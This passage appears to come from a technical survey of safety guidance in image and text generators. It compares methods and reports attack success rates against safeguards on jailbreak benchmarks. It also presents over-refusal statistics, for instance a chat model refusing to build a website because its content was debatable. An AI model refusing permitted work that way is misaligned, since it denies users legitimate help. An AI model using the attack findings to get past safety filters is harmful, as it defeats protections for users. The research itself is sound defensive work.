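Guidance can change what a picture shows only while the picture could still turn into something else. *Critical windows* (2024) introduced that term for the brief intervals in which a diffusion model settles particular features. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extended the theory to language models and described an experiment for finding a window. Noise is added to a finished picture of a cat, and the model then removes it. After a little noise the result is still a cat, but after a lot it may be a dog, so the model determines the animal between those two noise levels. The equivalent for text is to cut off the end of a story about a cat and have the model finish it again.

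A short calculation shows why large features settle first. Suppose a generator has two equally common modes, each a single point, at a distance μ on either side of zero. After noise has been mixed in, images from the right-hand mode cluster around √a · μ, where a is the aₜ of the mixing formula. At the centre of that cluster, Bayes' rule gives the right-hand mode log-odds of

2aμ² / (1 − a)

For μ = 4, the probability of the right-hand mode rises from 73% at a = 0.03 to 98% at a = 0.11, while the image is still mostly noise. For μ = 1, the same rise happens between a = 0.33 and a = 0.67. Two compositions lie far apart because they differ in thousands of pixels, while two versions of a small detail lie close together.

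The sampler also matters. In an example from *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026), a sampler that keeps adding fresh noise leaves the mode undecided until the window. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the mode, so guidance has to move the image across the boundary into a different mode.

This becomes much harder later in sampling. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* proves, for a simplified model with two modes, that the weaker mode is surrounded by a region that an image cannot leave at any guidance strength. The proof covers guidance towards a prompt that fits both modes, whereas a safety classifier distinguishes harmful modes from harmless ones. But the classifier must still overcome the model's pull towards the nearest mode, which grows stronger during sampling. In the two-point example, this pull equals the image's distance from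 the mode's centre divided by 1 − a. A classifier push of size 5 can therefore hold the image 4.5 units from the centre at a = 0.1, but only 0.05 units away at a = 0.99. A late push may blur or recolour a harmful picture, but it will rarely produce a different scene.

*Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) tested the timing of guidance with a method that pushes images away from a set of unsafe reference pictures. The attack success rate was lowest when the push acted only during the first 20% or 40% of sampling. Moving the push later made it less effective, even with the same total guidance. Continuing the same push for longer also raised the attack success rate.

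The theoretical argument treats safety as a margin that is positive for safe images and negative for unsafe ones. In the worst case, the unguided model makes a negative margin more negative at a rate of L times its size, so an early push also prevents later growth. If L = 5 and the image must be safe 40% of the way through sampling, a push at the start has e² ≈ 7.4 times the effect of the same push at the deadline. The argument assumes that the push points towards safety near the boundary, which may not hold for harm unlike any of the reference pictures.

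Other kinds of guidance also have most of their effect before the final steps of generation. In *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), switching off guidance after 12 or 16 of 20 steps hardly changed a standard measure of image quality, but switching it off after 6 made the score noticeably worse. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that fill in masked words, although the point after which guidance added little varied by prompt.

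Early guidance can alter harmless pictures for the worse, because their composition is settling at the same time. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), strong, constant guidance turned an ambiguous dark patch into the beginnings of a fifth cup, and the later steps kept it. A schedule with weaker early guidance produced four cups. Early safety guidance could change a harmless scene in the same way.

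In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) describe earlier research in which applying negative prompts too early sometimes produced the unwanted object, and applying them later worked better. This seems to contradict the results for Safety-Guided Flow, perhaps because that method pushes away from actual pictures, while a written description gives a less reliable direction when the image is mostly noise. A single schedule is unlikely to suit every prompt. *SafeGuide* reports that unsafe content emerges at different stages for different prompts, and therefore trains a controller to adjust the guidance strength during sampling.

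### Saturated classifiers and short samplers

Even a well-timed push can be too weak if the classifier is saturated, meaning that its output hardly changes when the image does. Write g for the probability of harm and z for its log-odds. A sampler that simply tries to lower g follows the gradient

∇g = g · (1 − g) · ∇z

This push fades when g is close to either 0 or 1. At g = 0.999, where the image is almost certainly harmful, the push is only a thousandth of ∇z. Standard classifier guidance instead follows the gradient of log(1 − g), the logarithm of the safety score, so its push fades only when the classifier is confident that the image is safe.

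Choi and Yoon also use the logarithm in VESFlow, a method for flow-matching generators. It changes the predicted velocity by

λ · t / (1 − t) · ∇g / (1 − g)

where λ sets the strength and t falls from 1, for pure noise, to 0, for the finished image. A cap on t keeps the first steps from becoming infinitely large. The classifier works on the clean-image estimate, and the gradient is taken with respect to that estimate. Choi and Yoon regard the fading at low g as an advantage, since raising λ left a picture from a safe prompt almost unchanged. It protects unrecognised harm equally well. Saturation can also make the push late. If the classifier is confident that an early, blurred estimate is safe, it gives almost no push while the content is settling, and a strong one only once the harm has become clear.

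Generators that need only four to eight steps leave little time for correction. Small pushes don't have enough steps to build up, and large ones can damage the image. Guo and Du show a winter landscape from a four-step model with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake remained, and the trees became heavily oversaturated. VESFlow works better with short samplers. When Choi and Yoon tested it on a four-step model, only 15.2% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 7.5% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced nudity. To save time, however, it skips the correction when a prompt isn't close enough to any entry on a list of unsafe words. If the list misses a harmful prompt, the image classifier is never applied to the result.

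### Harmful and harmless features that overlap

An object is difficult to remove from a generated picture if it nearly always appeared with another object in the training images. Guo and Du tested this with harmless, extreme cases, such as a bicycle without wheels. Their method, VSF, reverses the influence of the negative prompt inside the network's attention layers, most strongly in the parts of the image that respond most to the unwanted object. VSF scored 0.42 for avoiding the object, or 0.545 at a stronger setting. Other methods for few-step models scored between 0.32 and 0.38, and ordinary negative prompting in a slower model scored 0.30.

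The same difficulty arises when an unsafe feature is tied to the subject the user asked for. Let one unit vector point away from the harm and another away from the harmless content, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. With c = 0.8, a unit push against the harm also removes 0.8 units of harmless content. The sampler can subtract the overlapping part, but the remaining push has only 1 − c² = 36% of the original effect on the harm. Raising the guidance strength could make up for this if the directions were exact, but in a real model they are estimates, and a much stronger push also multiplies their errors.

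### Pushing away from reference pictures

Safe Denoiser, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the written description with a set of unsafe pictures. Let h be the probability that a noisy image will turn out unsafe. The model's clean-image estimate is then a weighted average of what the image would look like if it were safe and if it were unsafe:

E_data = (1 − h) · E_safe + h · E_unsafe

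Solving for the safe estimate gives

E_safe = E_data + [h / (1 − h)] · (E_data − E_unsafe)

The multiplier is the odds of harm, and Dynamic Negative Guidance (Koulischer et al.) uses the same factor. In a two-dimensional test, the exact multiplier kept samples out of the unsafe region and covered the whole safe region. Halving it let some unsafe samples back in. Doubling it kept them out but also removed samples from the safe area next to the unsafe region.

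In a real generator, Safe Denoiser has to approximate both unknowns. It estimates E_unsafe by averaging the reference pictures, giving more weight to those that could plausibly have produced the current noisy image. It replaces the odds with a measure of how close the noisy image is to the references, multiplied by a constant. It applies the push only during roughly the first fifth of sampling, because the averaged pictures disturb fine detail later. With 515 references, the method adds about 0.02 seconds per image.

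Safety-Guided Flow works in a similar way but uses a different measure of distance. For reference pictures y₁ to y_N, the push on an image x is proportional to

Σ exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²) · (x − yᵢ)

σ sets the range of each reference's push, which is strongest at a distance of σ and falls to 0.2% of that maximum at 4σ. Stopping guidance early also protects image quality. When Kim, Kim and Park used the method to keep a model from copying its training pictures, guidance throughout sampling gave a worse FID than early guidance (43.1 compared with 32.4) and reduced the copying only slightly more.

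Reference pictures can cover harm that is hard to put into words. With four versions of *The Scream* as references, Safe Denoiser removed Munch's style and kept Barbie. But its protection varies by category. On CoPro, a benchmark with seven kinds of harm, adding Safe Denoiser to Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the average probability of inappropriate content from 0.170 to 0.151. The probability fell from 0.247 to 0.169 for self-harm but rose slightly for hateful and shocking content.

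### Decoupled Safety Control

Overlapping features are the main target of *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which appeared in October. The method, DSC for short, adds a correction to Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. Those safeguards use one description of harm to decide what to avoid, where to push and when to stop. DSC makes these decisions separately at every step:

1. It measures how well a possible push matches the current signs of harm, how well the harmless content would survive, and how far the two directions overlap.
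2. It rules out any push whose overlap, measured as a cosine, is above 0.56, or which fails a minimum standard for preserving harmless content or for the area affected.
3. From what remains, it chooses the push with the strongest evidence of harm. This can be a full push or a balanced one that leaves out some of the overlap. If nothing remains, it adds no correction.
4. It scales the correction to about the size of the original safeguard's and starts to fade it out after 72% of the steps.

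For a push g and a direction h that preserves the prompt's harmless content, the balanced version is

g − γ · (g · h / ‖h‖²) · h

γ rises with the overlap and reaches 1 when the overlap reaches its limit of 0.56. At that limit, the balanced push still keeps 1 − 0.56² = 69% of its effect along g, ignoring any restriction to part of the image. Beyond it, only the original safeguard acts, so the balanced push doesn't help in the cases with the most overlap.

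The results below are attack success rates for nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as judged by NudeNet. FID measures the distance between images generated from ordinary captions and real photographs.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 |
| … with Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.6 |
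| … with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.8 |
| … with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 |
| … with Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 |
| … with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 |
| … with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 |

DSC did best on all three collections, and it added only 0.16 seconds per image when combined with SAFREE. Automatic judges can give conflicting ratings, but human annotators who didn't know which method had produced each picture ranked the methods the same way on MMA-Diffusion. They rated 15.3% of the images unsafe when Safe Latent Diffusion was combined with DSC, compared with 44.1% when it was combined with Safety-Guided Flow. With SAFREE in place of Safe Latent Diffusion, the figures were 13.1% and 47.9%.

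Timing seems to matter as much as overlap. Replacing DSC's parts one by one with SAFREE's defaults raised the MMA-Diffusion rate from 16.7% to between 39.4% and 49.2%. The largest rise came from replacing the part that controls strength and fading. DSC doesn't choose between categories of harm, so it has no specific way to handle conflicting directions, but it still lowered the probability of inappropriate content in all seven CoPro categories with both safeguards.

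### Running several candidates at once

Particle methods, a use of what statisticians call sequential Monte Carlo, select among unfinished images instead of pushing them. The sampler runs several candidates, or particles, side by side. At chosen steps, it does the following:

1. It estimates each candidate's safety score and raises it to the power w.
2. It divides the result by the candidate's value at the previous check, or by 1 at the first check. This ratio is the candidate's weight.
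3. It draws a new set of the same size, in proportion to the weights. Promising candidates may appear several times, and others disappear.
4. It continues from each copy with fresh randomness.

If a candidate image scores 0.5, 0.8 and finally 0.9 at successive checks, its weights are 0.5, 0.8 / 0.5 and 0.9 / 0.8. Their product is 0.9, because the intermediate scores cancel. With enough candidates, the results approach the target distribution even if the early estimates were poor, as long as the last check uses the finished image's actual score. Ordinary guidance does not correct for poor early estimates in this way.

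Suppose six of eight candidates would end in harm the classifier recognises and score 0.05 each, while the other two would end in a safe picture and score 0.99 each. At w = 1, one round of resampling raises the expected share of safe candidates from 25% to 1.98 / 2.28 = 87%. Resampling needs no gradient, so a saturated classifier can still separate candidates whose scores differ, and there are no gradient directions to conflict. A developer can multiply separate scores for violence and sexual content, which gives a low weight to any candidate that fails on either one.

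Resampling can still come too late. If each of eight candidates independently has a 90% chance of settling into a harmful mode, there is a 43% chance that all eight will, and later resampling can then only choose among harmful pictures. Selection also can't find an image that the generator never draws, such as a bicycle without wheels. Eight candidates take about eight times as much computation as one, and the survivors may all descend from a single candidate, which reduces variety.

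For text, the candidates are unfinished passages, and each is weighted by an estimate of how likely it is to end safely. Resampling has to begin while some passages can still avoid harmful content. Copies of a passage share the same opening, so late resampling can vary only the endings.

All of these methods can miss kinds of harm that they don't cover. CASG and DSC start from the safeguard's description of harm, reference methods detect only what resembles their pictures, and a particle method can easily copy a harmful candidate that the classifier scores as safe. A developer who finds a missing kind of harm has to add words, pictures or training examples for it. With a combined word list, each addition may also weaken the guidance away from harms already listed.

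## Guidance in text generators

An image sampler can estimate the whole picture early on, but a program that guides ordinary text generation has only the words written so far. The safety score therefore has to become a forecast. By Bayes' rule, the guided probability of each next token is

p(next token | text so far, safe) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · V(text so far + next token)

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to one. V, the value, is the probability that the finished text will be safe if the unguided model carries on from that point. It averages the safety score s over all possible continuations:

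V(opening) = Σ p(continuation | opening) · s(opening + continuation)

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) points out that the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens, so every practical method has to approximate V.

### Why the text so far is not enough

Suppose a model starts with opening a or opening b, each with probability 0.5. Neither opening is harmful in itself, but half of the continuations of opening a are harmful and none of those of opening b are. Exact conditioning on harmless text weights opening a by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and opening b by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the share of opening a should be 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. A classifier that scores only the text so far gives both openings the same score, so the share of opening a stays at one half.

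The effect of guidance depends on when the harm becomes recognisable. If the harm is recognisable while the text can still take a harmless turn, guidance can block it. All the finished texts are then safe, but half of them, rather than a third, start with "a". If the harm is recognisable only in the last words, a quarter of the finished texts are harmful.

Hard rules cause the same distortion. In an example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a model writes three random binary digits, and the rule is that exactly one of them must be a 1. The sequences 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3. If a program only blocks digits that would make the rule impossible to satisfy, the probabilities become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because the program doesn't account for how many valid endings each first digit leaves.

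A higher guidance strength w can make the error worse. The correct factor is the average of sʷ over the continuations, but it is common to take the forecast V, which is the average of s, and raise it to the power w. If every finished text has a score s of either 0 or 1, then sʷ = s, and a's correct share is one third for any w. Using Vʷ at w = 5 instead reduces a's share to 0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 1), or 3%, although half of its continuations are harmless.

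### From PPLM to DExperts

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, adapted gradient guidance to text. A language model stores numbers that summarise the earlier words, and these can change gradually even though the words themselves cannot. For each new token, their method, PPLM, does the following:

1. A small classifier reads the model's internal numbers and estimates the probability of the desired property.
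2. Backpropagation finds the change to the stored numbers that would raise this probability fastest. PPLM makes 3 to 10 small changes, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the original predictions.
3. The model predicts the next token again from the altered numbers.
4. The program draws a token from a blend of the new and original predictions.

Without the penalty and the blend, the text quickly becomes unrealistic. The repeated updates are also slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.1 seconds per token with PPLM and 0.06 seconds for the same model without guidance.

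GeDi itself took 0.095 seconds. It uses a second, smaller language model trained on labelled texts, which can predict the next token as it would appear in a safe text or in a toxic one. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(safe | text) = p(text | safe) / [p(text | safe) + p(text | toxic)]

GeDi scores every token in the vocabulary with two runs of a small model, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate. It then raises each token's score to a power and multiplies it by the large model's probability for that token. Because the training labels describe whole texts, each score partly reflects how the text might continue. However, it is based on how the training texts continue, which may differ from what the large model would write.

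In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict the outcome directly. They cut each training text after every token and gave each opening the label of the whole text. Given enough texts from the model in the two-opening example, such a classifier would learn a value of 0.5 for a and 1 for b.

In one test, Yang and Klein had FUDGE complete rhyming couplets with a ten-syllable line. For one line that had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE followed the seventh syllable with "pretty clear" rather than "clear", so that the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable. It satisfied all the rules of metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM. Yang and Klein stress that FUDGE cannot guarantee the desired property, because the classifier is approximate and, to save time, scores only the 200 most likely tokens.

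Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, compared the predictions of two smaller models. They trained an expert on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert on toxic ones, then multiplied the large model's probability for each token by

(p_expert / p_anti-expert)^α

With α = 2, a token that is four times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert keeps only a sixteenth of its original weight before rescaling. Dividing by the anti-expert's probability carries the same risk as negative prompting, since a very small denominator can make an odd token extremely likely. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues first discard tokens that are improbable under the large model.

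The tests used GPT-2 with 10,000 non-toxic prompts (1,000 for PPLM) and 25 continuations per prompt. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so a lower figure usually means more fluent writing. The last column gives the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
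|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The expert in DExperts matters because it writes in the same style as the anti-expert. Comparing the two cancels out what all online comments have in common and leaves mostly the toxicity. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train an anti-expert that brought DExperts close to GeDi's level of toxicity.

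### Better forecasts and fewer interventions

Weng and colleagues' method, TRACE, makes the sum over all continuations manageable by training a simpler model, a hidden Markov model, to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves through a series of hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for the next token and the next state. Since the future depends only on the current state, TRACE can work backwards from the end of the text and compute the sum without listing every continuation.

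This works only with a very simple safety classifier, one that multiplies together a fixed weight for each token:

s(text) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(xₙ)

TRACE scores each word separately, so "kill" has the same weight in a threat as in instructions for closing a computer program. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity doesn't depend only on individual words. Even so, TRACE cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 25.4% to 2.6% on GPT-2 and took only 1.1 times as long as unguided generation. Their comparison with older methods is less informative because most of its figures come from earlier papers. It lists PPLM at 51.8%, about twice the rate of the unguided model.

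Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, tried to limit the harm that guidance does to safe answers. Their program uses rejection sampling, accepting a token only if its estimated safety is at least a set threshold. It doesn't favour safer tokens among those that meet the threshold.

With exact values, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

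c / (1 − c) · average of (1 − p) / p

where p is the probability that the unguided model answers a prompt safely. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 2.8%. In the two-opening example, a threshold just above 0.5 removes opening a completely, and with it a third of all the safe texts, which is almost exactly what the bound allows. A threshold just below 0.5 leaves a at one half. The filter therefore can't produce the correct share of one third, but it does limit the loss.

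In practice the values are estimates, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers. On prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the share of answers judged harmless rose from 76% to 93.5%. Controlled Decoding, which reweights every token by its estimated value, reached 79.5%, though at the weakest of the strengths they tried. Reaching 93.5% required a threshold that allowed the filter to change up to 85% of safe answers. The limits on two other datasets were 45% and 65%. A change may be a single word, but these rates are far from selective. The same language model judged both the training examples and the final answers, which may have inflated the results.

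### Text diffusion models

A text diffusion model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, predicting all the missing tokens at each step. Guidance can therefore use a rough draft of the whole text, much as it does in image generation. The basic rule multiplies the probability of each possible next draft by a classifier's score for that draft, with the score raised to the power of the guidance strength.

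*CtrlDiff* (2025) explains why classifier guidance is hard to apply to text. Tokens are discrete, so there is no direct gradient to follow, and ten masked positions with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens give about 10⁴⁷ possible drafts. *CtrlDiff* therefore scores each position within a block separately, as if it were independent of the others. This makes the calculation feasible, but the classifier may miss harm that arises from a combination of words within the block.

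Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026) apply negative guidance to text diffusion in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*. Their method is similar to Dynamic Negative Guidance, and each new token raises or lowers the estimated probability of the unwanted class. They also show that classifier-free guidance combines different distributions in text and image models, so a guidance strength that works for images may have a different effect on text.

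*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) adapts Safe Denoiser, the image method that pushes away from unsafe reference pictures. The text version averages unsafe reference texts position by position, weighting each by how well it matches the words already in the draft, and makes the resulting words less likely. In the exact formula, a reference that disagrees with even one word in the draft gets no weight. This would soon rule out every reference, so the method allows some mismatches. As with images, it applies the push only early in generation.

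Guidance modestly reduced the share of unsafe answers to toxic prompts, from 38.4% to 32.6% with a small model called MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% with the larger LLaDA. MDLM's answers to harmless prompts stayed as close to the reference answers as without guidance. With LLaDA-1.5, guidance reduced the success rate of one attack designed for diffusion models from 43.6% to 29.0%, but reduced that of another only from 64.3% to 62.8%.

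The method also had a side effect: on ordinary attack prompts, it lowered the refusal rate of a version of LLaDA trained to follow instructions from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. Answers that the judge didn't count as harmful thus replaced most of the refusals, but neither figure measures whether those answers were useful. Yusuf and colleagues describe the method as an additional safeguard that cannot certify a text as safe.

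### Detoxification and minority dialects

Two 2021 studies examined what happens to harmless text when developers make language models less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM, GeDi, fine-tuning and output filtering to GPT-2. To vary the dialect while keeping the meaning roughly the same, they paired harmless tweets in African-American English with equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English. A third set mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

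The model's perplexity measures how badly it predicts the tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. Without guidance, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, this ratio rose to almost 400.

Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 half-tweets in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but they lowered the quality of the continuations more in African-American English. Workers preferred GeDi over GPT-2 for staying on topic half as often in that dialect as in the other. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training labels. Annotators often mistake an unfamiliar dialect for toxic language, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities,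 so a classifier learns to associate the names of these groups with toxicity.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) used a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. The output filter generated up to four continuations and kept the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. The figures are shares of prompts for which at least one of 25 outputs counted as toxic.

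| Safeguard | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM and output filter | 23% | 3% |
| Both, with strictly filtered training data | 8% | 1% |

Guidance alone left toxic continuations for three quarters of the toxic prompts, and the simple filter did much better. But after strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of the remaining high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring outputs from the model with the most strictly filtered training data. Further guidance with a similarly biased classifier could therefore remove more harmless mentions of gay people than actual toxicity.

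Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, and text in African-American English, than at predicting text about or by the majority groups. However, this kind of test can miss severe losses of content. Suppose a filter passes all other texts but only 1% of texts about actresses. Texts about actresses could become almost a hundred times rarer, but the average prediction loss per token on a 100-token text about an actress would rise by at most ln(100) / 100 = 0.046, which is tiny compared with the model's usual loss of 3.4 on such texts.

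Later studies have looked more at the variety of the output than at dialect. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that a safety instruction placed before the prompt did little to reduce toxicity and made the output much less varied. Weng and colleagues compared TRACE with a form of preference training on GPT-2 and found that both reduced the share of toxic output to 2.6%. Preference training made the continuations much more predictable, lowering their entropy from 52.1 to 39.5, while TRACE kept it at 52.5.

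### Harms that no single sentence shows

Some harmful texts contain only ordinary words. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which a woman rejects a man's advance and he then grabs something. The story can turn violent depending on whether the next word is "his" or "her". A list of toxic words would miss this difference, but DExperts can respond to it because its anti-expert assigns one continuation a higher probability than the other.

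Harm can also build up over several sentences. A false but persuasive political message may contain no sentence that a toxicity classifier would flag. Methods that treat words separately are especially weak against this kind of harm. TRACE multiplies fixed weights, and Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that averaging reference texts position by position loses the connections between words. Even a good classifier needs enough text to score accurately. Welbl and colleagues found that the usual test length of 20 tokens could be too short, and that automatic scores agreed better with human ratings on longer passages.

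Some harms appear only across many texts. Suppose a model writes a hundred short stories about engineers, and 95 of the engineers are men. Each story is harmless on its own. If a classifier that scores the stories one by one gives them all the same score, guidance leaves the proportion at 95% at any strength. Correcting the proportion would require a target for the whole collection.

### Why chat systems mostly use training and filters

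Einbinder and colleagues describe preference-based training as the leading way to make language models safe. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers and then reward it for answers that people prefer. This training often has the same kind of target as guidance, but the extra computation happens before release instead of during each answer. Training can also teach a model to explain a refusal or suggest an alternative. Many systems also filter prompts or answers.

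Guidance is harder to fit into a busy service because the program needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens at every step, and most methods must score those candidates before the program can choose the next token. GeDi and FUDGE also require the guiding model to divide text into the same tokens as the generator. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), which uses a small safety-trained model to steer a large one, has the same requirement. Training avoids this work during generation, but developers must repeat it when the base model or the safety rules change.

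### Over-refusal

Like guided models, trained chat models sometimes answer harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds over-refusal rates between 0.26% and 40.70%. Many of the wrongly refused prompts concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive topics. Llama-3-8B, for instance, declined to create a website because its content would be debatable.

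Models that refused more harmless requests were no safer. The correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests was −0.03, practically zero. This suggests that a developer can reduce one error without increasing the other by the same amount. But the models differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one model more cautious.

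A model that refuses often may still be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biology prompts with different levels of risk and scores them with Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 85% of harmless ones has a J of only 0.05. Kimi K2.6 refused most often of the models tested, but its J was close to zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7, although it refused about half as often.

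Better training examples near the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer can reduce over-refusal with a small loss of correct refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained two models to refuse certain political requests and added closely matched harmless requests for them to answer. Over-refusal near the boundary fell by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in the other, while correct refusals fell by 3 and 4 points. Scores on general tests of harmfulness and over-refusal changed little, so the benefit seems limited to the kinds of request that the added examples covered.

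## How the two errors are measured

A test has to measure both lost benign content and surviving harmful content on the same model at the same settings, because a model can avoid one error entirely while doing badly on the other. A generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would produce nothing harmful, but it would also lose all benign content. Removing the safeguard would prevent that loss but let harmful content through.

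A sound test also has to break each error down, because an average can hide large differences. It reports the rate of surviving harmful content for each kind of harm and each source of prompts, and the rate of lost benign content by subject and by the group of people shown. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested Safe Latent Diffusion, the early form of negative guidance, on five collections of risky prompts. At the medium setting, it lowered the average share of unsafe images from 67.6% to 59.8%. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, however, the share was 98.1% both with and without it.

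Both errors change with guidance strength, so the test should cover several strengths. *SAFREE* (2024), which introduced the prompt-editing method of the same name, reports enough figures to show how both errors change for Safe Latent Diffusion. The first three columns of figures give the share of images that are unsafe. TIFA is the percentage of questions about a harmless prompt that are answered correctly from its image, so higher is better.

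| Safeguard | I2P | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 80.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 14.2% | 93.4% | 94.2% | 78.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13.1% | 86.1% | 92.0% | 76.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 11.5% | 74.2% | 83.7% | 72.0 |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 38.4% | 58.5% | 79.0 |

SAFREE did better on all four measures than Safe Latent Diffusion at any of the three strengths, so too high a setting does not explain Safe Latent Diffusion's loss of fidelity. Testing the maximum setting alone would not have shown this. The comparison still depends on the measure, because by FID, which compares whole sets of pictures, Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting changed ordinary pictures less than SAFREE did (31.5 against 36.4).

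### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts written to evade safeguards that produce output a judge rates harmful. It depends on the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge as well as the model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined how often those first three factors differ between the rates that researchers compare.

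One published comparison of attacks on a chat model reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and in effect succeeded if any of them worked, while the second had only one attempt. If an attack works 1% of the time, the probability that it works at least once in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

The average success rate for single attempts doesn't show how many requests would succeed if repeated. If every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, nearly all of them will succeed within 49 attempts. The average is also 20% if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, but then repetition doesn't raise it. Reports should therefore give the rate for one attempt, the rate for a stated number of attempts, and how much the rate varies between prompts.

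Some test prompts aren't harmful. One collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of its ten prompts on political activities would clearly break the provider's policy; seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high attack success rate on such prompts may simply mean that the model is helpful.

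Collections with the same name can also contain different prompts. *Decoupled Safety Control* used 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, while Yousaf and colleagues used 107. Unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on 79.7% of the first set and 98.1% of the second.

Some papers report a count instead of a rate. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in the unguided model's output for the 4,703 I2P prompts, and 15 after safety training. One picture can contain several exposed body parts. With one picture per prompt, 646 detections would mean that 14% of the pictures contained nudity if each nude picture had one detection, or 7% if each had two.

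The judge's mistakes affect every such figure. Let a be the true rate of harmful output, d the share of harmful outputs that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. On average,

reported rate = d · a + f · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful output half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly. Yet the reported rates of harmful output are 60% and 46%. They differ because the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful outputs (d) and 30% of its harmless ones (f), but 76% and 16% of the second model's. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to compare two models.

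False alarms matter most when harm is uncommon. With d = 90% and f = 5%, a model whose true rate is 1% gets a reported rate of 5.9%. A tester who has measured d and f against human labels can reverse the formula:

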